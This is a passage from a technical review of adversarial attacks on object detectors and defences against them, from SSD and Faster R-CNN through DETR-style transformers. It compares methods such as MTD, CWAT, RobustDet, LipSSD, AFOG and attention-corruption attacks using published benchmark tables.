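The two losses often call for different changes to the image, however. Where the class loss rises if a pixel gets brighter and the box loss rises if it gets darker, an attack on their sum follows whichever effect is larger. Zhang and Wang concluded that training on the summed loss produces compromised attacks. Their method, MTD, keeps the two attacks apart:

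1. Start from a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Take one step of size ε that raises the class loss, and clip the result to the budget.
3. From the same starting point, take one step of size ε that raises the box loss, and clip again.
4. Compute the total loss on both altered images and keep the image with the higher value.
5. Update the weights to lower the total loss on that image.

Each update needs about three gradient computations, compared with eleven for ten-step PGD. The table shows Zhang and Wang's AP50 measurements for SSD on PASCAL VOC after different kinds of training at ε = 8.

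| Test images | Trained on clean images only | Trained with class loss attacked | Trained with box loss attacked | Trained with total loss attacked | Trained with MTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.1 | 46.7 | 51.9 | 38.7 | 48.0 |
| Classification attack | 1.5 | 21.8 | 23.7 | 18.3 | 29.1 |
| Regression attack | 0.0 | 32.2 | 26.5 | 27.2 | 31.9 |
| DAG | 0.3 | 28.0 | 17.2 | 26.4 | 28.5 |
| RAP | 6.6 | 43.4 | 43.6 | 40.8 | 44.9 |

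MTD scored best under three of the four attacks, and training on attacks against the total loss scored worse than MTD under all four. Training on the class attack protected better against the box attack than training on the box attack did. This may be because the box loss covers only matched anchors, so the box attack gives the network little training on false detections.

### Does the choice of single-stage detector matter?

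Zhang and Wang also applied MTD to other single-stage detectors. RFB and FSSD are variants of SSD: RFB widens the area of the image that each prediction draws on, and FSSD merges feature maps of different resolutions. The table shows the AP50 scores after MTD training, grouped by backbone.

| Backbone | Detector | VOC, DAG | VOC, RAP | COCO, clean | COCO, RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkNet53 | SSD | 26.2 | 46.6 | 20.9 | 18.8 |
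| DarkNet53 | FSSD | 29.4 | 46.8 | 23.5 | 20.9 |
| DarkNet53 | YOLOv3 | 27.6 | 44.3 | 24.0 | 21.5 |
| ResNet-50 | SSD | 22.9 | 39.1 | 18.0 | 16.4 |
| ResNet-50 | RFB | 27.4 | 48.7 | 24.7 | 21.6 |
| VGG16 | SSD | 28.5 | 44.9 | 27.8 | 16.5 |

On COCO, the better detection heads raise accuracy in general but add little robustness beyond that. Under RAP, YOLOv3 scores 2.7 points higher than SSD with DarkNet53, and RFB scores 5.2 points higher than SSD with ResNet-50. But YOLOv3 and RFB are also more accurate than SSD on clean images. With DarkNet53, all three detectors keep 89 or 90% of their clean score. With ResNet-50, SSD keeps 91% and RFB 87%.

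SSD with VGG16 keeps only 59% of its clean score, a much smaller share than with ResNet-50. Its robust accuracy is still about the same (16.5, against 16.4 with ResNet-50) because the VGG16 version has a much higher clean score.

The ranking on COCO doesn't hold on PASCAL VOC, where YOLOv3 scores lowest under RAP of the three DarkNet53 detectors. YOLOv3 also used images of 416 by 416 pixels, while the others used 300 by 300, so its lead on COCO may come partly from the higher resolution. RAP is a fairly mild test here too. On PASCAL VOC, the MTD-trained SSD with VGG16 scores 44.9 under RAP but 29.1 under the classification attack.

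### CWAT and objectness-aware training

Later work changed which loss the training attack raises. An ordinary detection loss is summed over all matched anchors, so a bus with 40 matches counts twenty times as much as a bottle with two. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (Chen, Kung and Chen, 2021) introduced CWAT, which divides each class's loss by its number of matched anchors and then averages over the classes, so the attack gives the bus and the bottle equal weight.

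CWAT's gains were small. In Chen and colleagues' own tests under the classification attack, CWAT scored 22.4 on PASCAL VOC and 14.2 on COCO, while a fast version of MTD scored 22.1 and 13.0. A version of CWAT without the class weighting did slightly better on PASCAL VOC, at 22.9, but reached only 10.0 on COCO, where images tend to contain more classes.

Choi and Tian extended MTD's idea to YOLOv4. They made three altered copies of each image, each by taking one step to raise a different loss (objectness, box or class). They then trained on the copy with the highest total loss together with the clean image. They compared this method with training on each loss alone. For both training and testing they used ε = 4, and the test attack took ten steps on the objectness loss.

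| Attack used in training | KITTI | COCO traffic classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 22.2 |
| Class loss | 39.3 | 31.7 |
| Box loss | 37.9 | 33.2 |
| Objectness loss | 49.4 | 33.3 |
| Total loss | 39.7 | 34.6 |
| MTD | 36.1 | 33.3 |
| Strongest of the three | 42.3 | 34.8 |

On KITTI, training on the objectness attack alone scored 21 points higher than ordinary training and almost 10 higher than training on the total loss. On the COCO classes, it did slightly worse than training on the total loss, and the strongest-of-three method led by only 0.2 points. Choi and Tian suggest that the class and box losses conflict more on KITTI, so ignoring both helps. In one KITTI image they examined, attacks on these two losses formed separate clusters, and the objectness attacks overlapped both.

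Training on class attacks alone also improved robustness to the objectness attack, by 10.9 points on KITTI and 9.5 on the COCO classes. The class loss doesn't include objectness, so the gain most likely came from more robust shared features.

Choi and Tian's absolute scores are probably too high. Their undefended YOLOv4 still scored 28.4 on KITTI under the objectness attack. At the same budget on COCO, Li and colleagues' 20-step classification attack reduced undefended versions of three other detectors to an AP50 below 2. The datasets and detectors differ, but a stronger attack might well lower Choi and Tian's scores and could change their order. Their comparison also gives only scores under attack, so it doesn't show how much each method reduced accuracy on clean images.

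### RobustDet and the re-evaluation of SSD

All of these defences lose a lot of accuracy on clean images. In *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) attributed this to a conflict between learning from clean images and learning from attacked ones. When they trained a robust SSD for a few steps on attacked images, its loss on most clean images rose. Training it on clean images also raised its loss on attacked ones, though less strongly.

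Their solution, RobustDet, uses different weights for the two kinds of image. A small network, the discriminator, examines the image first and outputs a set of proportions π. The detector then mixes several sets of convolution weights accordingly:

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i\,\theta_i$$

In principle, a clean image gets weights that suit clean images, and an attacked image gets more robust ones. Dong and colleagues reported an AP50 of 75.4 on clean PASCAL VOC images, 2.1 points below an ordinary SSD, and 41.5 under the classification attack. Adding a component that trains the features to reconstruct the clean image raised AP50 under that attack to 45.9.

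RobustDet, also called AARD, is the defence that failed when Li and colleagues shortened the attack's steps. They tried step sizes of a tenth, a quarter, a half and the full perturbation budget, and a quarter did the most damage. Their AP50 scores for SSD at ε = 8 appear below, beside the original papers' scores for the classification attack. None of the detectors had an adversarially pre-trained backbone.

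| Training | Published, classification attack | Clean | Classification attack | Regression attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | – | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Plain adversarial training | – | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| MTD | 29.1 | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| CWAT | 22.4 | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 |
| RobustDet | 41.5 | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

Once an attack with small steps gets past the discriminator, RobustDet probably uses its weights for clean images, which would be about as vulnerable as an ordinary SSD's. Dong and colleagues tested attacks of up to 20 steps and found that robustness held steady. But when the step is as large as the budget, each update moves a pixel to the limit or back to its original value, so extra steps do little to refine the attack.

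MTD and CWAT protect SSD, but no better than plain adversarial training does. The three methods score within 1.4 points of each other under the classification attack, and their ranking changes from one attack to the next. Zhang and Wang found that attacking the total loss during training gives much worse results, but that finding did not replicate. The attack alone doesn't explain MTD's drop from 29.1 to 19.6, because Li and colleagues trained their own version, starting from an SSD already trained on clean PASCAL VOC images.

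### LipSSD: limiting sensitivity by design

*LipSSD* takes a different approach and limits how strongly SSD can react to any small change in the image. The limit is the Lipschitz constant K, which bounds the change in a network's output g for every perturbation δ:

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \le K\,\|\delta\|_2$$

The constant for a whole network is at most the product of the constants of its layers. If each of 20 layers could double a change, the output could change about a million times as much as the input. If every layer has a constant of 1, the change can't grow. LipSSD achieves this in almost every layer by restricting the convolution weights and replacing the usual activation and pooling functions. The exceptions are one pooling layer, which has a constant of 3, and the part that predicts boxes, which has no limit on its constant.

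This defence depends on the type of detector more than adversarial training does. *LipSSD* uses SSD partly because SSD's layers are easy to restrict. Region proposals and some YOLO modules are harder to restrict, and how to restrict a transformer's attention layers is still an open problem. The restrictions also rule out ordinary pre-trained backbones.

The experiments use a different perturbation budget, which limits the square root of the summed squared changes to pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A budget of 3, spread evenly over a 300 by 300 colour image, changes each value by about 1.5 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. An attacker can instead concentrate the change in a few pixels, so these scores aren't comparable with those at ε = 8.

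With an attack budget of 3 on PASCAL VOC, LipSSD scored 16.6 under the classification attack and 33.2 under the regression attack, compared with 1.8 and 2.6 for an ordinary SSD. However, its AP50 on clean images was 56.6, compared with 78.7 for the ordinary SSD. SLipSSD, a version with looser limits, scored 65.1 on clean images but 7.4 and 16.4 under the two attacks. The next table shows how SLipSSD combines with MTD at a budget of 5. The last three rows are versions of the TOG attack.

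| Attack | SSD | SSD with MTD | SLipSSD | SLipSSD with MTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 64.1 | 65.1 | 61.2 |
| Classification | 0.8 | 16.8 | 2.7 | 13.2 |
| Regression | 1.7 | 33.3 | 7.2 | 31.9 |
| DAG | 0.0 | 15.1 | 0.7 | 20.3 |
| Invent objects | 0.7 | 32.6 | 8.3 | 36.2 |
| Hide objects | 0.9 | 33.1 | 7.3 | 34.7 |
| Change labels | 0.5 | 38.4 | 13.6 | 53.7 |

MTD gives far more protection than SLipSSD's limits do, at almost the same clean accuracy. Adding the limits to MTD slightly lowers accuracy under the classification and regression attacks, which MTD trains on, but raises it under the other four, by as much as 15 points when the attack changes labels.

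Ordinary design choices also made a large difference in these experiments. A version of MTD closer to Zhang and Wang's original, with batch normalisation (a common step that rescales a network's internal values) and the SGD optimiser, scored 46.6 on clean images and 7.5 under the classification attack. Without batch normalisation and with the Adam optimiser, MTD reached the 64.1 and 16.8 shown in the table. That gap is much larger than any Li and colleagues found between MTD, CWAT and plain adversarial training.

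LipSSD loses less accuracy on narrower tasks. On KITTI, with a budget of 1, it scored 76.8 on clean images and 65.3 under the classification attack, compared with 79.8 and 22.9 for an ordinary SSD. Training took about twice as long, but the finished detector runs at normal speed. In attacks that invent objects, a mostly shapeless pattern could make the ordinary SSD detect a car that wasn't there, while the patterns that fooled LipSSD tended to follow car-like shapes in the image.

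### SSD and FCOS with the same kind of backbone

*LipSSD* also tested FCOS, which has no anchors. Both detectors used a VGG backbone and the same general training procedure, so this comparison of designs with and without anchors is closer than most. The scores below are for versions without adversarial training or limits on sensitivity, at a budget of 1. LARD is a set of simulated aerial images in which the detector must find runways.

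| Attack | KITTI, SSD | KITTI, FCOS | LARD, SSD | LARD, FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8 | 78.7 | 95.1 | 96.5 |
| Classification | 22.9 | 35.1 | 2.6 | 16.0 |
| Regression | 27.5 | 36.9 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Invent objects | 21.1 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Hide objects | 32.7 | 57.5 | 16.0 | 5.2 |

FCOS holds up better than SSD under every attack on KITTI, although the two are almost equally accurate on clean images. The number of candidates doesn't explain this well. At the 1024 by 1024 pixels used here, SSD's standard layout would have roughly 100,000 anchors, while FCOS has about 22,000 positions. The larger number should make it easier for an attack to make SSD detect objects that aren't there, but harder to hide real ones. On KITTI, FCOS leads by more than 20 points under both kinds of attack, but on LARD it does worse than SSD when the attack hides runways.

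Limiting the sensitivity of both detectors closes most of the gap on KITTI, where LipSSD scores 65.3 under the classification attack and FCOS scores 69.0. On LARD the gap widens, with LipSSD at 22.4 and FCOS at 67.1, though the limits also lower FCOS's clean accuracy from 96.5 to 88.8.

These detectors differ in more than their anchors. FCOS also combines coarse and fine feature maps in a feature pyramid, predicts centre-ness and assigns objects to positions by a different rule. RetinaNet would be a better comparison for FCOS because it is a single-stage detector with anchors and a similar feature pyramid. The comparison would come close to isolating the effect of the anchors if RetinaNet used one anchor per position and FCOS's rule for assigning objects, and both detectors were adversarially trained on the same schedule.

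## What does set-prediction matching change?

An attack does not change the training targets of SSD's anchors or Faster R-CNN's proposal network. DETR, by contrast, assigns targets by comparing its predictions with the true objects, and a perturbation changes those predictions. An attack on DETR can therefore change both a query's output and its training target.

### The matching cost and a worked example

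DETR computes a cost for every pair of a true object and a query. For an object with class c and box b, and a query j that gives this class the probability p and predicts the box b̂, the cost is

$$C_j = -p_j(c) + \lambda_1\,\|b-\hat b_j\|_1 + \lambda_2\,L_{\mathrm{IoU}}(b,\hat b_j)$$

The matching cost is low when the query gives the right class a high probability and predicts a box that fits. The second term sums the errors in the box's position and size. The third measures poor overlap in a way that treats small and large boxes alike. The two λ values are fixed weights.

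DETR then looks for the assignment with the lowest total cost, giving each object exactly one query. With 7 objects and 100 queries, there are about 80 trillion possible assignments, but the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such problems, finds the best one without trying them all.

Suppose an image contains a car (A) and a cyclist (B), and the detector has only three queries. The costs below are invented.

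| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car (A) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Cyclist (B) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Query 1 is the best match for both objects, but it can be assigned to only one. If query 1 goes to the car, the best remaining match for the cyclist is query 2, and the total is 0.40 + 0.60 = 1.00. If query 1 goes to the cyclist and query 2 to the car, the total is 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95. This is the lowest possible total, so query 1 must predict the cyclist, query 2 the car and query 3 "no object".

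Now suppose a perturbation raises the cost of pairing the cyclist with query 1 from 0.50 to 0.56 and leaves the other five costs unchanged. The old match now has a total cost of 1.01, while the alternative still has a total cost of 1.00, so the alternative is chosen. Query 1's target is now the car and query 2's is the cyclist, although the objects haven't moved.

### Fixed and recomputed matches

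An attacker can compute the match once, on the clean image, and hold it fixed. This gives PGD a stable objective but can reward harmless changes. If a perturbation makes queries 1 and 2 swap their outputs, the detector still returns the same car and cyclist, and AP doesn't change. But under the fixed match, both queries count as wrong and the loss rises sharply. The attack may then use its budget on swaps that don't affect the detections.

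Recomputing the match at every step avoids this problem, because the new match follows the swap and the loss stays low. The attacker then solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(x+\delta,\ \hat\sigma(\delta)\big),\qquad \hat\sigma(\delta)=\arg\min_{\sigma}\sum_{i} C_{i,\sigma(i)}(x+\delta)$$

where σ assigns a query to each object i. The difficulty is that PGD follows a gradient that is valid for only one match. If a step flips the match, the next gradient may point in a quite different direction.

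The loss can also jump when the matching flips, because DETR uses probabilities in the matching cost but logarithms of probabilities in the loss. Suppose all boxes fit equally well. Query 1 gives "car" a probability of 0.6 and "cyclist" 0.3, and query 2 gives them 0.4 and 0.1. The two possible matchings have the same cost, since 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.3 + 0.4, but the class loss is 2.81 if query 1 is matched to the car and 2.12 if it is matched to the cyclist. Any tiny change that breaks the tie determines which loss applies.

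Standard DETR training recomputes the match whenever it computes the loss, so an attack that raises the training loss also recomputes the match. A thorough evaluation would run the attack both with the match recomputed and with it held fixed, then keep the more harmful image.

Flips could make adversarial training harder. DETR computes a loss after every decoder layer, with a separate match each time, so a ten-step attack on a model with six decoder layers involves 60 matches per image before a single weight update. If many of them flip, the perturbation may be weaker than it could be, and a query may receive conflicting targets for nearly identical images. But recomputing the match might also help training. When an attack disables one query but another still detects the object, the new match assigns the object to the query that works. Both effects are conjectures, and a limited search found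 no study that counts flips under attack.

### Denoising queries bypass the matching

Matches are unstable even during training on clean images. In *DN-DETR*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attributed DETR's slow training partly to this instability. They measured it by matching the same validation images after consecutive epochs and counting the queries whose target had changed. The flip in the example would count as two changes. COCO's validation images contain 7.36 objects on average, so the average count can't exceed 14.72 per image, which it would reach only if every object moved to a new query.

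DN-DETR reduces the instability by adding an easier task that needs no matching:

1. Copy every true box and label, and add noise. The centre of a box moves by up to 20% of its width and height, its sides grow or shrink by up to 40%, and about a fifth of the labels change to a wrong class.
2. Feed the noisy copies into the decoder as extra queries, next to the ordinary ones.
3. Train each extra query to recover the true box and label that it came from.
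4. Train the ordinary queries through matching, as before.
5. Drop the extra queries once training is over.

For a box of 100 by 50 pixels, the centre could move up to 20 pixels sideways and 10 up or down. Each extra query has a fixed target, which is the object it was copied from. A mask stops the ordinary queries from reading the noisy copies, which would reveal the correct answers. Without the mask, AP fell from 43.4 to 24.0.

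Training with five noisy copies of each object raised AP on COCO from 42.2 to 44.1 after 50 epochs. Fewer targets changed than in DAB-DETR, the detector on which DN-DETR builds. Li, Zhang and colleagues also added denoising to other DETR-style detectors, which gained between 1.2 and 2.6 points. Faster R-CNN, which has no one-to-one matching, gained only 0.5. This supports the view that denoising helps mainly by bypassing the matching, though the Faster R-CNN version used noisy boxes without noisy labels.

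In an earlier experiment, however, Sun and colleagues trained a new DETR using the matches from a fully trained one. The steadier targets sped up early training but made little difference to final accuracy. If the same held under attack, unstable matching would lengthen adversarial training without lowering final robustness.

Denoising might be more valuable in adversarial training, because perturbations can't change a denoising query's target. These queries also use the attacked image features, so they would give the backbone and encoder a consistent training signal. A possible drawback is that a training attack that raises the whole loss would use part of its perturbation budget on denoising queries, which don't exist at test time.

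Neither idea has been tested. Li and colleagues chose DN-DETR for their backbone study because it trains quickly, and with adversarially pre-trained backbones it was about as robust as Faster R-CNN and FCOS. They didn't train a version without denoising for comparison. Denoising doesn't protect a detector on its own, because without adversarial training, their classification attack reduced DN-DETR's AP from 41.4 to 0.1 at a budget of only 4.

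### Adversarial training of DETR-style detectors is rare

A limited search for work since 2025 found only one other case of adversarial training on a DETR-style detector. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a different purpose, to repair detectors that contain a backdoor. Such a detector works normally until a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, appears on an object, and then it mislabels or misses that object. The repair uses PGD to generate perturbations that imitate the unknown trigger, and trains the detector to resist them.

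Dunnett and colleagues tested FCOS, YOLOv5 and DINO, a later DETR-style detector with a form of denoising. Each perturbation stays inside the box of one chosen object, and the attack loss covers only the predictions matched to that object. FCOS may have many such predictions, but DINO usually has one. The match is computed on the altered image, so it can change during the attack. If it does, the perturbation starts to act on a different query.

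After the repair, the backdoor's median success rate across the three detectors on PASCAL VOC was 16%, compared with 94.5% for the best of the older repair methods. The detectors kept a smaller share of their original clean accuracy than with the older methods, by at most 10 percentage points. The experiment shows that adversarial fine-tuning is practical for a group of detectors that includes DINO, but it doesn't show how robust DINO becomes, because the tests used triggers and not PGD attacks on the repaired detector.

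The effect of the matching would be fairly simple to measure directly. One could record the match at every PGD step and count the changes, as Li, Zhang and colleagues did between epochs. One could then train the same detector with and without denoising queries, starting from the same backbone and using the same attack, to see whether fewer changes lead to higher robust accuracy.

### Duplicates without non-maximum suppression

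DETR has no NMS step for attacks such as Daedalus and Phantom Sponges to exploit. Its output is also fixed at 100 predictions, so an attack can't slow it down by adding thousands of boxes.

However, the queries still have to exchange information in the decoder to avoid duplicates. An attack could in principle disrupt this exchange so that several queries report the same car, and no later step would remove the extra boxes. Adversarial training could also make the exchange more robust, but it can't change NMS, which is a fixed rule. Published AP scores don't show how often either happens, since they don't separate duplicates from other false detections.

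### How attention spreads a local change

A convolution combines information from neighbouring positions, so a local change spreads gradually from layer to layer. In DETR's encoder, every position can draw on every other position within a single layer. For position t, each attention unit computes

$$o_t=\sum_s A_{ts}\,v_s,\qquad A_{ts}=\frac{e^{z_{ts}}}{\sum_u e^{z_{tu}}}$$

where v holds the information at position s and z is a score for how relevant s is to t. The weights A add up to 1 for each t.

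The exponential lets one position dominate. The street scene from the first section had a feature map of 42 by 25, or 1,050 positions. If all scores for t were equal, each position would have a weight of about 0.001. Raising one position's score by 7 would multiply its exponential by about 1,100 and increase its weight to 0.51, so more than half of what t receives would come from that position, however far away it is. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) exploits this with a visible patch in the top left of the image that makes DETR miss objects elsewhere.

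Many newer versions, including Deformable DETR and DINO, use deformable attention, in which each position reads from only a few points whose locations the network predicts from the features. This makes it harder for one position to draw attention from the whole image, but an attack can still change which points the network reads and how it weights them.

### Standard attacks on four versions of DETR

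There is much more evidence on undefended detectors. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) attacked four versions of DETR on COCO and KITTI. The versions use ResNet-50 or the deeper ResNet-101, each with or without DC5, which doubles the resolution of the feature map.

The experiments used three established attacks. FGSM takes a single step in the direction of the gradient's sign. PGD took ten steps with a perturbation budget of 10. C&W (Carlini and Wagner) has no fixed budget and searches for a small perturbation that changes the labels. A constant c sets how much weight the search gives to producing wrong labels relative to keeping the perturbation small.

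Nazeri and colleagues also designed an attack that uses the losses DETR computes after every decoder layer, which give an attacker gradients from each layer. It first takes one step against the class losses of all the layers. It then runs a version of C&W for up to 200 steps, adding the box losses from all the layers.

The table shows AP on COCO. The FGSM results use a budget of about 13, the PGD results use the larger of two step sizes, and the C&W results use the largest c.

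| Detector | Clean | FGSM | PGD | C&W | Intermediate losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.0 | 29.3 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| DETR, ResNet-50, DC5 | 43.3 | 30.9 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 30.0 | 6.0 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| DETR, ResNet-101, DC5 | 44.9 | 32.2 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 3.4 |

The intermediate losses give no consistent advantage. The new attack does more damage than PGD to the two DC5 versions but slightly less to the others. On KITTI, AP was between 6.1 and 7.5 under the new attack and between 2.3 and 3.4 under PGD. The new attack's perturbations are less visible than PGD's, which was part of the aim. The attack differs from ordinary C&W in its first step, its box losses and its use of earlier layers, so the results can't show how much the earlier layers contribute.

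These scores probably overstate DETR's resistance to PGD. The two step sizes were about 8 and 25, against a budget of 10, and the re-evaluation of RobustDet showed how much large steps can weaken an attack. Li and colleagues used smaller steps and less than half the budget, yet left DN-DETR with far less accuracy than DETR kept here. However, their attack also took twice as many steps, and the detectors aren't identical.

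### Transfer within the DETR family and beyond

Nazeri and colleagues also tested each perturbation on the other detectors. Their transfer rate is the AP lost by the detector being tested, divided by the AP lost by the detector the perturbation was made for. PGD images made for the ResNet-50 DETR with the smaller step size had transfer rates of 106 to 109% on the other three DETR versions. Rates above 100% are possible because those versions start from a higher AP and can therefore lose more.

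The same images transferred to a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone at a rate of 55%, meaning that it lost about 18 points where DETR lost 32.5. The intermediate-loss attack transferred less well, at 44%, compared with 87 to 99.5% within the DETR family. This is consistent with its use of losses that Faster R-CNN doesn't have. FGSM was the weakest attack on DETR but transferred best to Faster R-CNN, at 67 to 71%.

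On KITTI, the PGD images made for the ResNet-50 DETR had a transfer rate of 78% on Faster R-CNN. This rate overstates the transfer because Faster R-CNN had a higher clean AP (55.3, compared with 37.8 for DETR), so it could lose more points while keeping a larger share of its accuracy. It lost about 26 points and kept 53% of its clean score, while DETR kept 12%.

The four versions of DETR share a design, a training method and closely related backbones, so the high rates within the family don't show that the matching or the attention is their common weakness. Attacks in the other direction, from convolutional to DETR-style detectors, are even weaker against DINO, as a later section describes.

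### AFOG: one attack for twelve transformers

Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, tested a wider range of detectors with an attack called AFOG. It combines a perturbation P with a map A that strengthens or weakens P at each pixel:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\,(x+A\odot P)$$

The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel, and Π keeps the result within the budget. AFOG starts with every value in A at 1 and random noise in P. At each step it updates both to raise the sum of the class and box losses, using the detector's predictions on the clean image as the correct answers. Yahn and colleagues call A an attention map, but it is part of the attack, not the detector, so AFOG also works on detectors without a transformer. Learning the map made the attack about 15% more effective on average than a version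 without it.

AFOG has two variants. AFOG-V makes objects vanish by pushing the detector towards an empty list of detections. AFOG-F creates false detections by treating the detector's low-confidence boxes as certain. AFOG and both variants use ten steps and a budget of 8. The table gives AP on COCO for ten of the twelve transformers.

| Detector | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | AFOG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
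| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

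DETA gives up one-to-one matching, assigns several queries to each object and brings back NMS, but AFOG-V still reduces its AP to 3.7, close to the scores of the other large models. DETA and AlignDETR seem much more robust than the others when judged by the general version of AFOG alone, but DETA's advantage seems to come from a poor fit between that version and the detector. Size also offers little protection, since AFOG-V reduces the AP of EVA, which has over a billion parameters, to 4.1.

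AFOG-V is stronger than AFOG on every transformer except the ResNet-50 DETR. Unstable matching might be part of the reason. When the target is an empty list, every query's target is "no object", so there is nothing to match and the gradient can't be disturbed by matches that flip. A simpler explanation is that hiding objects is easier than finding a new wrong answer for each of them. An attack that targets wrong answers under a fixed match could help distinguish the two explanations.

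AFOG is also highly destructive to older detectors, so two-stage, single-stage and transformer-based detectors are all vulnerable without a defence. On PASCAL VOC, the attack reduced Faster R-CNN's score from 67.4 to 2.4, SSD's from 76.1 to 0.5 and YOLOv3's from 83.4 to 2.3. These scores aren't comparable with the AP scores on COCO, so they aren't evidence that transformers resist AFOG slightly better.

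DETR's standard preprocessing resizes every image, which could weaken a perturbation that an attacker computed at another size. Resizing mixes neighbouring pixels, so a perturbation that adds 8 to one pixel and subtracts 8 from the next largely cancels out. Resizing is unlikely to be a reliable defence, though, because an attacker who knows about it can include it in the gradient calculation.

### Attacking the encoder's attention directly

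Yahn and colleagues noticed that AFOG also disrupts the detector's own attention. In an image of an elephant, a point on the animal at first attended to the rest of its body, but by the eighth step it no longer did. In images where the attack failed, the attention patterns stayed largely intact. Nazeri and colleagues saw similar damage from PGD and C&W. Neither observation shows whether damaged attention causes the missed detections or only accompanies them.

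Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, made attention the target. Their attack ignores the detector's output once it has located the objects in the clean image:

1. Find the positions inside the boxes that the detector predicts on the clean image.
2. Record the attention scores z of these positions in the last encoder layer.
3. Construct a corrupted version of the scores, for instance one in which all scores are equal.
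4. Use PGD to bring the scores on the altered image as close as possible to the corrupted version.

The attack needs no matching because its loss involves no boxes or labels. With ten steps and a budget of 8, making all scores equal reduced the ResNet-50 DETR's AP from 42.1 to 0.97, while random noise of the same size left it at 39.9. Three other targets, which reversed the scores, shuffled them or moved the highest score to the least relevant position, left AP between 1.3 and 2.6. Attacking the last encoder layer, whose output goes straight to the decoder, was most effective. Attacking an earlier layer left AP between 2.6 and 7.4.

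The attack also works on deformable attention, though less consistently. Reversing the weights reduced the Swin-L DINO's score from 56.8 to 1.4, but shuffling them reduced it only to 9.2. The attack doesn't depend entirely on one form of attention, since perturbations made for the ResNet-50 DETR reduced the ResNet-50 DINO's score to 12.2, and those made for DINO reduced DETR's to 12.4.

Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention itself. The random-noise test supports only the narrower conclusion that a carefully chosen perturbation does far more harm than noise. The perturbation can change the attention scores only by first changing the backbone's features, and those changes could harm detection by themselves. A useful control would be an attack that distorts the features by the same amount but leaves the attention scores unchanged.

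Jayasundara and colleagues compare their attack only with AFOG's general version, but AFOG-V damages DINO more than equalising the attention weights does. It leaves an AP of 1.5 rather than 4.2 with ResNet-50, and 4.1 rather than 11.6 with EVA. On the original DETR, the attention attack is clearly stronger, leaving an AP of about 1, compared with 4.5 or more for AFOG. DETR's global attention may therefore be easier to exploit than DINO's deformable attention. A strong attack doesn't have to target attention, though, since the plain classification attack that Li and colleagues used on DN-DETR left an AP of 0.1 with half the budget.

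## Which kind of detector ends up most robust under equal training?

After the same adversarial training with the same backbone, the three kinds of detector end up with similar robust accuracy. The DETR-style detector does slightly better than the other two, but its lead is no larger than the effect of changing the optimiser.

The main evidence is one COCO experiment in the backbone study by Li, Chen and Hu. They released the study in 2023, revised it in February 2025 and published it that year in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*. They trained one detector of each kind: Faster R-CNN (two-stage), FCOS (single-stage) and DN-DETR (DETR-style).

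### Three detectors with one backbone

All three detectors use ResNet-50. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a later defence from an overlapping team, describes the training recipe it reused from this study. The recipe starts from a ResNet-50 already adversarially trained on ImageNet. The whole detector then trains on COCO for 48 epochs with the AdamW optimiser, and the learning rate drops to a tenth after epoch 40. Images are 800 pixels on the shorter side and at most 1333 on the longer. On eight GPUs, this takes 34 hours for Faster R-CNN, 26 for FCOS and 32 for DN-DETR.

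Using one input size avoids a problem in the comparison of SSD with Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC. Resizing can also change how strong an attack appears. Winter and colleagues ran AFOG on an undefended DETR with a budget of 30. The detector scored 13.2 on the altered images at the size AFOG had used, but 66.6 after they were resized to their original size.

Li, Chen and Hu tested the trained detectors with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 4. The table shows their results for the adversarially pre-trained backbone. AP75 counts a detection as correct only if its IoU with a true object is at least 0.75.

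| Test | Measure | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | AP50 | 49.3 | 46.6 | 49.1 |
| Classification attack | AP50 | 25.5 | 25.2 | 27.7 |
| Combined attack | AP50 | 29.3 | 24.0 | 27.4 |
| Regression attack | AP75 | 17.0 | 28.0 | 25.0 |

Undefended versions of the same detectors score below 2 under the classification attack, so adversarial training recovers more than 20 points for each of them. The adversarially trained detectors differ from one another by at most 2.5 points. Li, Chen and Hu conclude that the detection head matters little for robustness.

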